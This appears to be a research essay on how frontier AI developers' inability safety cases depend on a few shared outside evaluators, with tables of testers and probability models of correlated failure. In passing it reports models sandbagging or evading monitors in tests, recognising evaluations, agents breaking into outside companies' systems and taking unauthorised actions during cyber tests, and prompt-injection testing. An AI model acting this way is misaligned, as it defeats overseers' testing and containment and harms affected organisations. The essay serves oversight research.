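# Shared evaluators and correlated failure in AI developers' capability claims

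## What an inability claim rests on

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before release for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. If the model does badly enough, the developer can make an inability claim, which is the argument that the model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to cause the harm, even with its safeguards removed. Much of the evidence for such claims comes from evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models or check the developer's own tests. Evaluators include government institutes, nonprofits and specialist contractors.

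Competing developers use many of the same evaluators, and often the same tests. A flaw in a shared test can hide a dangerous ability in several companies' models at once, so inability claims that seem independent can be false together. How much this matters depends on what a single claim needs to be true.

### The inability argument

The format for these arguments, the safety case, comes from older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and the railways. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the format to AI. In this version, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below an acceptable limit, such as 0.1%. The developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause the harm in any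 realistic setting (inability), that existing restrictions would stop it from doing so (control), that it could cause the harm but would not (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for the system (deference).

Inability is the simplest of these, but the standard is strict: the model has to be harmless even if anyone could download it and remove its protections. First, a red team takes the attacker's side and lists the ways a user, or the model itself, could cause the harm. Trying those strategies would often be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out the strategies either. Some of Clymer and colleagues' examples now look modest. One, which stands in for a terrorist using a chatbot to develop a biological weapon, requires the model to score above 50% on questions about the subject. Recent proxies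 are closer to real work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes one from the testing of OpenAI's latest models, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

The model must then fail these tasks even after a serious attempt to make it succeed. A developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that the model lacks one is much harder, since it may do far better with a different prompt. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on human demonstrations of the task. This adds the assumption that fine-tuning will bring out whatever ability the model has. They concede that researchers do not yet understand well when this holds.

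The claim rests on two further premises about what happens after release. The first is that the model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even though it may learn from its conversations and outsiders may retrain it or build better scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. The second is that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies, which is hard to justify because no team will think of everything. Clymer and colleagues respond by proposing a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the model fails even at easier versions of the task, so that moderate later gains would not make it dangerous.

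An inability claim is usually a statement that a model is still below a capability threshold, a level set in advance at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds called High and Critical. Anthropic has CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons.

### A cyber claim from top to bottom

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest worked example. Three of its seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and four at the British government body that tests frontier models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute. The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until test results can support them directly. It also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence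 for it.

The top-level claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk. One branch below it covers cyber risk, which is divided into novel and conventional attacks. Nobody can test in advance for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so for those the developer promises to monitor the threat and withdraw the model quickly if necessary. For conventional attacks, the developer writes scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the scenario that Goemans and colleagues follow, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks available. The developer claims that the model cannot make this person as good at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure as a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years in the profession. The template deliberately uses the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a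 model that doesn't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The next step replaces the power station or water company with proxy tasks. These are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. The pass mark should be the score an apprentice would get, ideally established by giving the challenges to real people. The lowest step is a test result showing that the model did not reach the pass mark in a given set-up, such as an automated run with a human who can offer hints. This result supports the claims above it only if the score is right and the testers got the model's best performance. According to Goemans and colleagues, the second condition can fail because the testers did not try hard enough or because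 the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Outside evidence can enter at nearly every step:

| What the developer has to establish | What outsiders can supply |
|---|---|
| The list of major risks is complete | Assessments by third parties, including government authorities |
| New kinds of attack will not go unnoticed | Threat monitoring by specialist organisations |
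| The attack scenarios are the right ones | Risk modelling by recognised bodies, or a check on the developer's own; help from national cyber authorities where attack methods are secret |
| The proxy tasks and pass marks are adequate | Expert estimates and validation of the choice of tasks |
| The test set-up suits the scenario | Expert input and validation |
| The score is correct | An independent review or a second analysis |
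| Elicitation was good enough | A review of the records of individual runs, published elicitation guidelines, and audits of the developer's quality management |

Outside input matters most where the developer has a reason to be lenient. One defeater in the template is that commercial pressure may lead whoever picks the tasks to choose ones the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues propose outside validation or a common task standard as a remedy. For elicitation, they point to guidelines from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Both remedies make sense for one developer, but if every developer adopts them, all the cases come to depend on the same few references. Besides reviewing, evaluators often run their own tests, whose scores the developer then publishes.

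### Missed capabilities and false alarms

An evaluation can miss a dangerous ability that the model has (a missed capability) or suggest a danger that the model does not pose (a false alarm). Only a missed capability makes an inability claim wrong. The developer assumes that if the model could cause the harm, it could do the proxy task, and that if it could do the proxy task, the testing would have shown it. Because the testing did not show it, the developer concludes that the model cannot cause the harm. A missed capability means that one of those two assumptions was false. A false alarm is consistent with both, because it shows only that success on the proxy task does not imply danger in the world, and the inability claim does not depend on that implication.

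After a false alarm, the developer makes no inability claim. It adds safeguards that the model did not need, and these inconvenience users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it conceded in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI knowingly risked a false alarm with GPT-5. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

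Recent tests have produced errors of both sorts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published with the model, gives it full marks on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. OpenAI warns that the score may be too high because the model had probably met some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. An inflated score makes a false alarm more likely.

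Refusals can make a model's score understate its ability. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training, but answers more questions and is open only to approved laboratories. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Both scores are below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Rosalind passed that mark, with 85.0%, only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which may overstate what the model knows. Still, a tester who took Astra's raw score as a measure of its ability would have badly understated it. The error would have had little effect in this case, since OpenAI already rated Astra as High.

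### Claims given up and claims still made

Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to fail first as models improved, because a system able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each abandoned several of these arguments.

In cybersecurity, neither company now relies on a claim of inability for its strongest models. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. OpenAI still claimed that summer that the GPT-5.6 models did not reach Critical, because in testing they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. It dropped that claim on September 3 with GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without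 human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI and Irregular, an outside contractor, produced different evidence for the Astra rating. OpenAI's own experts had the model attack a widely used browser. OpenAI reports that after 29 hours Astra could run its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox, on a build that lacked some of the usual defences, and that 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Irregular also found a large improvement, with Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6's strongest version. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two groups may define "hardened" differently. Still, a developer with only Irregular's results could have drafted an inability claim about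 fully hardened targets, and OpenAI's browser test gives reason to doubt that claim. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports the same limit in Irregular's tests of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November and also rates as Critical.

In biology and chemistry, both companies still make the stronger claim but no longer make the weaker one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that the company was already treating a product as High in July 2025. OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 the same rating, one level below Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has a section on tests for Critical biological ability. For GPT-6 Astra, these tests included a proxy task on how coronaviruses enter cells, with a threshold of 0.75. The model scored 0.42, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45. OpenAI admits that setting the threshold is difficult,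 and it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to do so.

Outside evaluators disagree about GPT-6.2. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), completed 18 days after SecureBio first had access to the model, describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological ability. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that another evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. This is conjecture, but it has some support. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, and Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising an evaluation than its predecessor.

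Anthropic accepts that its strongest models have CB-1 capabilities, that is, they could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It denies that they have reached CB-2, the point at which a model could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons. Anthropic makes this judgment "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. It made the same judgment about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the results of a trial of that model with expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it, and without such a figure an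 outsider can hardly tell how close the claim is to failing.

The claims about AI research are the most contested. OpenAI now says that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement but that the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, from the same release, does not. Anthropic said in September that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers, and that METR's findings agreed. thezvi rejects the company's view of Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate is for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in ability. The thresholds also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revisions to those for AI research and novel weapons.

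A developer that gives up an inability claim usually relies on its safeguards instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Capability tests still matter in this case, because in Clymer and colleagues' scheme a control argument has the same structure as an inability argument, except that the model and its users must be unable to get past the restrictions. An evaluator that underrates the model can also wrongly conclude that the restrictions will hold.

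### One case for each developer

Both published formats treat a developer's case as self-contained. Clymer and colleagues begin with the collection of systems that one developer wants to deploy, and their last step is to ask how parts of that collection could cause harm by interacting. Goemans and colleagues ask whether outsiders have checked the scenarios, the tasks and the elicitation, but not which other developers' models those outsiders have checked. UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and thezvi lists it among the outside evaluators of GPT-6.2. Each company can truthfully cite an independent test, but a mistake in the institute's methods could weaken both companies' cases at once. Neither format has a place to record that evidence shares its source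 with a competitor's.

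## Which outside testers work for which developers

Most public information about this overlap comes from the developers' own reports, and OpenAI is unusually open about naming its testers. At least five outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that UK AISI examined the model's alignment (whether it stays within the limits people set) and monitorability (whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading its reasoning and watching its actions). Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested biological ability, and Gray Swan, a security company, tried to hijack the model with instructions planted in outside material. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three further sets of tests, all of hacking ability. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI also lists a biology evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal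 body that tests frontier models.

The group of outside testers has changed little in a year. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) as its outside testers. Another company surveyed preferred not to disclose its testers.

Google has also said little about its outside testers. Fortune (2025) asked whether the company had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to American or British government testers and got no direct answer. thezvi complained that Google's material on the later Gemini 3 still did not name the outside testers. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, found that Google mentioned "external raters" for the Gemini app but did not identify them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* names Apollo Research. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*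 (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but CAISI is the only outside tester that can be confidently linked to xAI.

The table combines these reports with the agreements and investigations described below. "Unknown" means that this evidence neither confirms nor rules out a relationship.

| Evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
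| UK AISI | Alignment and monitorability of GPT-6 Astra; raw reasoning visible, limited time | Cyber tests of Mythos 5 with the developer's cyber safeguards off; no access to Mythos 5.1 before release; tested Mythos 5.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| CAISI | Biology (GPT-5.5); access before and after release by agreement | Risk area unknown; access before and after release by agreement | Risk area unknown; access before and after release by agreement | Unknown | Risk area unknown; access before and after release by agreement |
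| METR | Software tasks (GPT-5.6 Sol), including a version without refusals; six days on site after an incident, with Redwood Research | AI research ability (Mythos 5), access unknown; three weeks testing internal monitoring | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage (GPT-6 Astra); three days, near-final version, reasoning visible | Unknown | Unknown | Found that Muse Spark often recognised tests; access unknown | Unknown |
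| Irregular | Hacking ability (GPT-6 Astra); access unknown | Built cyber challenges that Anthropic runs before release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SecureBio | Biology (GPT-6 Astra); pre-release versions with and without refusals | Helped write virology tasks; direct access unknown | Source of a virology test used on Gemini 2.5 Pro; direct access unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gray Swan | Hijacking by planted instructions (GPT-6 Astra); version with safeguards on | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
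| Sequitur Research | Biology (GPT-6.2); access unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The OpenAI column is full partly because the company is open about its testers, so the emptier columns don't prove that other developers use fewer. Irregular's row almost certainly lists too few developers, because a fault in one of its test environments affected four of them in 2026.

The cells also represent very different amounts of work. Apollo had three days with Astra and could run tests in volume on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and the model often voiced suspicion that it was being tested (in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting). UK AISI did not manage to complete its agentic tests of monitorability, in which the model works through a task with tools. A developer can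 truthfully list both organisations as outside evaluators, but a reader who sees only the list will overestimate how much they checked.

### The two government institutes

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency. It signed research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that by then it had renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to match the new administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces those priorities to directives from the Commerce Secretary and to the president's AI Action Plan.

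CAISI can now test models from five American developers before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen. The five do not include Meta, so Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* overstates the coverage when it concludes that every major American frontier developer takes part. The public announcements contain little detail about which risks CAISI tests for at each company, so most of its row in the table gives only the access.

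The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has been testing frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It once had extensive access to Anthropic's systems. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with unreleased configurations, early safeguards and internal security information. The testers tried to get past the protections, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. A year later, the company declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports concern about this in the British government. By November, UK AISI was again testing an Anthropic model, Mythos 5.2, before release.

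The refusal is hard to explain from public information. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, but it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way after a US government review, and UK AISI still tested that model. In the weeks before the refusal, UK AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the institute's cyber tests, and Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations. Neither Anthropic nor the British government has said publicly whether any of this was the reason.

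The two institutes are not fully independent of each other. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions a set of pre-release evaluations by both but omits the results. When two governments test a model together, the developer can cite two respected testers, but if they share tasks and methods, the evidence may be little stronger than that from a single test.

Testers and developers also share software. UK AISI, a British government body, ran its alignment tests of OpenAI's Astra with an internal version of Inspect Petri, in which other language models imitate the tools and websites that the tested model tries to use. Inspect is the institute's own open-source evaluation software, and Petri is an auditing tool first released by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Sharing tools saves testers from building their own, but it also gives separate organisations the same bugs.

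People also move between these organisations. Collin Burns, who was briefly director of CAISI in 2026, had been a researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone with that background knows how developers test their models and where the tests are weak, but may also bring a developer's assumptions about what counts as a good test. In Burns's case, a former employer also became a political problem.

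### METR goes inside

METR is the private evaluator whose role has grown most. Much of its work is still done the usual way, with remote access to a model through the developer's programming interface. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual refusals. It could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire written by METR.

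METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR discloses this at the top of the page, which is more than many evaluators do, but readers cannot tell what METR would have published without needing OpenAI's approval.

Three other arrangements go further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two as embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access like an employee's. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face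 during internal testing. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

METR's third agreement, with Anthropic, covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cyber tests. As Anthropic describes them, the terms are better on paper than those at OpenAI. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic staff found a set of transcripts that the company's first search had missed. They came from runs with internet access and included the fourth incident.

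Most of this embedded work examines whether a developer can monitor and contain its models, so it bears more on control arguments than on claims of inability. METR's ordinary testing, however, helps support an inability claim that is among Anthropic's most contested. Anthropic cited that testing in its assessment of Mythos 5's ability to do AI research, and later in the one for Mythos 5.1. METR also tests OpenAI's models and investigates incidents at both companies.

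Developers may come to share outside testers more than they do now. Charnock and colleagues report that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and that the heads of xAI and Microsoft have signalled general support. Few organisations have done this work. If several developers choose METR because it has already done it twice, the same habits and blind spots will affect the evaluations at all of them.

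### Why there are so few evaluators

Dangerous-capability testing needs rare knowledge, some of it secret. Government institutes can employ people with security clearances and use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Most private testers cannot, so they tend to specialise. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to measure how well human experts answer one of its sets of questions. Competing developers that want an outside opinion on virology all have few testers to choose from.

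Outside testers usually need the developer's consent, although some new laws require outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote developers' policies, under which Anthropic uses external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI works with them "when available and feasible". The wording in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is "where required or appropriate". The developer also usually decides how long testers have and which version of a model they test. Apollo, for example, could not compare Astra's suspicion of tests with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Apollo had never had access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 instead.

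Some of the developer's interests are legitimate. Embedded evaluators in particular may see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to worry about leaks, bad publicity and lawsuits, and suggest vetting the evaluators' staff and making them wait before working for a competitor. After its incidents, Anthropic set requirements for partners to meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These precautions are reasonable, but each makes it harder for a new evaluator to start, and established evaluators are the most likely to meet the requirements.

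Outside testing also takes time and money. The cyber test runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, and a proper evaluation needs many runs. Evaluators also compete for staff with companies that can offer shares. Burns gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to join CAISI. Developers, for their part, have to negotiate contracts, prepare special versions of the model and assign staff to answer questions. Going back to a tester that already has a contract and knows the set-up takes less time and money.

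Developers can therefore end up using the same few testers without planning to, since each can sensibly choose them on its own. A developer that picked an obscure tester would also invite suspicion that it had looked for a lenient one.

### What happens when a government changes course

Many companies rely on CAISI, but its position is weak. As of May 2026, it had no permanent legal standing, and Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. Burns lost the director's job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's testing agreement survived, and Tom's Hardware judges that CAISI's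 core work has stayed largely the same under both presidents. But the people who control the institute's budget and leadership clearly have views about individual developers.

If the government closed CAISI or cut its staff, five developers would lose the same evidence at once. They would lose it in the area where private testers are least able to replace it, because so much of the relevant information is secret. Outsiders would notice, though, because new system cards would have no CAISI results.

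A change of priorities would be harder to see. If officials told CAISI to spend more on cyberattacks and less on biology, all five developers could still truthfully say that the US government had evaluated their models. But the biology tests would be less thorough in every case, and a dangerous ability would be more likely to go undetected in all of them. This worry is more than hypothetical because the administration has already renegotiated the terms for OpenAI and Anthropic together. It is not clear from the announcements whether the revision changed any test.

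UK AISI depends on the British government for money and on foreign companies for models. It may also depend on the US government, if Washington limits who may use the strongest models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model remained below the CB-2 weapons threshold without a pre-release check by UK AISI. This weakened Anthropic's evidence but did not affect OpenAI's claims. A developer's decision usually affects only its own evidence, whereas a government's decision can weaken the evidence for a whole group of companies.

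### How much of a claim outsiders support

Outsiders rarely decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra is below Critical in biology follows from four tests that the company ran itself:

| What the model had to predict | Where the material came from | Astra's best score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly | Dyno Therapeutics built the test | 0.528 | 0.600 |
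| How small changes affect a human protein, SHP2 | Unpublished data from Velocity Bio | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | Unpublished data from an academic collaborator | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How bacterial viruses and the DNA they attack will evolve together | An existing, unpublished experiment | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 (lower is better) |

OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the model and, with advice from outside experts, set the thresholds. SecureBio's separate evaluation could contradict OpenAI's conclusion, but none of its results is among the four that OpenAI cites as support. This gives the claim some protection against a mistake by SecureBio, because OpenAI's own tests would have to miss the same problem for the claim to be wrong.

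The protection is weaker where the developer's own tests use the same evaluator's material. One of OpenAI's tests for the lower High threshold consists of 322 virology questions from SecureBio. OpenAI marks the answers by SecureBio's preferred rule and takes its 31% pass mark from SecureBio's study of the 36 virologists. A mistake in that study could therefore affect both OpenAI's internal result and the outside check on it. This test matters little now because OpenAI no longer claims that its strongest models are below High, but a developer with a weaker model could still use it in an inability claim.

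Other developers also use SecureBio's work. SecureBio helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers reported versions of SecureBio's virology test in different ways. It checked model reports against a list of what a good report on such a test should contain. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. With so little detail, outsiders often cannot tell whether two companies that used related tests made the same mistake.

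A developer can also depend on an evaluator without hiring it. Google used RE-Bench, a public set of AI research tasks that METR built, in arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous autonomy. For cyberattacks and deception, Google used internal data, according to the AI Agent Index. That part of its claim looks more independent of competitors' claims, but outsiders have no good way to check it.

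Some tests are private to one developer. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then introduce errors for the model to find. If those questions are misleading, they probably affect only OpenAI's claims, but nobody else is likely to notice. Outsiders also have to rely on Meta's word about how much one of Apollo's findings mattered. Apollo reported that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta then did its own follow-up and concluded that this had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

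Outside evidence matters more for claims about AI research. Anthropic's view that its models remain much less capable than its own engineers depends partly on how people work inside the company, which outsiders normally cannot observe. An evaluator with access to staff and internal models can correct the company's account in ways that public tests cannot. METR is the obvious candidate, but hardly anyone can currently check its work.

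Chinese developers are largely outside this network. None of CAISI's five agreements covers DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, so a faulty pre-release test at CAISI would not mislead them about their own models. However, CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek without the kind of agreement it has with American companies. An error in CAISI's methods could therefore also distort the American government's view of a Chinese model, but it would not make any claim by DeepSeek false unless DeepSeek had relied on the result.

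## How to calculate the chance that several claims are wrong together

The harm from this overlap depends on how often evaluators' errors coincide and on whether several errors at once are worse than the same number spread out. Reliability engineers have long worked on a similar problem. For example, four emergency pumps give a power plant little protection if one fault can stop them all.

### Two reasons for claims to fail together

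An inability claim is false only if the model has the dangerous ability and the evaluation misses it. For two claims about the same ability, the calculation is:

P(both claims wrong) = P(both models have the ability) × P(both evaluations miss it, given that both models have it)

Claims can therefore fail together because competing models gain an ability at the same time, or because their evaluations miss it for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two models has a 25% chance of having some ability, and that an evaluation misses it 20% of the time when it is there. Each claim is then wrong with probability 5%. The chance that both are wrong depends on what the two developers have in common:

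| Models gain the ability | Evaluations miss it | Both claims wrong | Other claim wrong, if one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Independently | 0.25% | 5% |
| Always together | Independently | 1% | 20% |
| Independently | Always together | 1.25% | 25% |
| Always together | Always together | 5% | 100% |

Only the shared misses are evaluator error. When models gain the ability together but evaluators err independently, learning that one claim is wrong still makes a second claim four times as likely to be wrong. Hiring different evaluators would not reduce this correlation. It could easily arise because competing developers train models in similar ways. The dates at which developers crossed capability thresholds give some indication of how closely their models keep pace.

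The 20% and 25% in the table are also so close that an investigator could hardly distinguish the two causes using only a list of false claims. To tell them apart, the investigator would need to know which models had the ability, including those whose developers never made a false claim.

### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include a shared cause. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests it for common-cause failures, in which several supposedly separate components fail for one shared reason. An engineer takes the total probability that a component fails and assigns a fraction of it, β, to causes that make all the components fail at once, and the rest to causes that affect only one component.

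This example uses four developers, each with one inability claim that is 5% likely to be wrong, and a β of 40%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. There is then a 2% chance (40% of 5%) of an event that makes all four claims wrong, such as a faulty test that misses an ability that all four models have. If that event does not happen, each claim still has about a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

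The probability that all four claims are wrong is about 2%. Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause, because the chance of four independent 3% errors occurring together is less than one in a million. If all errors were independent, the probability would be 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. The table gives the results for other values of β, keeping each claim's chance of error at 5%.

| Part of the error that is shared (β) | All four wrong | A given other claim wrong, if one is | At least one wrong |
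|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0006% | 5% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 14% | 17.3% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 42% | 13.5% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 100% | 5.0% |

Even a small amount of sharing greatly raises the chance that all four claims are wrong together. With β at 10%, that chance is about 800 times what it would be under independence. Multiplying the four error rates would therefore give a far too low estimate, even if each rate were correct.

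The third column gives the chance that a particular claim is wrong when another is known to be wrong. With β at 40%, two given claims are both wrong about 2.1% of the time. Dividing this by the 5% chance that a given claim is wrong gives 42%. So a developer that learns of a competitor's false claim has good reason to recheck its own, even without any sign of trouble.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects either every claim or none. In practice, a shared cause can affect only some of them. For example, METR tests models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mistake in its methods could affect two claims out of four. A more realistic calculation would give each group of developers its own shared causes, but it would need many more numbers that nobody has.

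### When one dangerous model is enough

In the last column of the table, the chance that at least one claim is wrong falls as sharing increases, from 18.5% under independence to 13.5% with β at 40%. This is because sharing makes errors more likely to occur together, while the expected number of wrong claims stays at 0.2 (four claims, each 5% likely to be wrong).

For some harms, it is better for errors to occur together. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon can try every model on the market and needs only one that can help. Three more equally capable models add little to the danger. So if each evaluation's error rate stays the same, the public is safer from this person when the errors occur together. A government that cared only about such harms would have no reason to worry about correlated errors between developers. It would do better to reduce the error rate or have a second evaluator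 check each model.

Failures that happen together are worse when safe models would have limited the damage from a dangerous one. If one model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it and customers can switch to a competitor, but switching doesn't help if all the competitors' models have the same problem. Losses may also grow faster than the number of dangerous models. For example, four models that can each help with cyberattacks could produce more incidents than responders can handle.

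### A lower error rate against a larger shared failure

The comparison so far assumes that sharing an evaluator leaves the error rate unchanged. A shared evaluator may make fewer errors, however, because it sees more models, can afford more specialists and can learn from mistakes made at several companies. Suppose that sharing cuts the chance of a false claim from 5% to 3%, but that every remaining error affects all four developers.

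To compare the two arrangements, count the cost of one false claim as 1. Let S be the extra cost of all four claims failing together, on top of the ordinary cost of four false claims. The expected losses are:

Four independent evaluators: 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 (the extra cost almost never arises)

One pool of expertise: 4 × 0.03 + 0.03 × S = 0.12 + 0.03S

These are equal when S is 0.08 ÷ 0.03, or about 2.7. Sharing is therefore worse only if simultaneous failure adds more harm than about 2.7 single failures, on top of the ordinary losses. The total harm would then be more than that of about 6.7 separate failures, compared with the 4 that simple addition gives.

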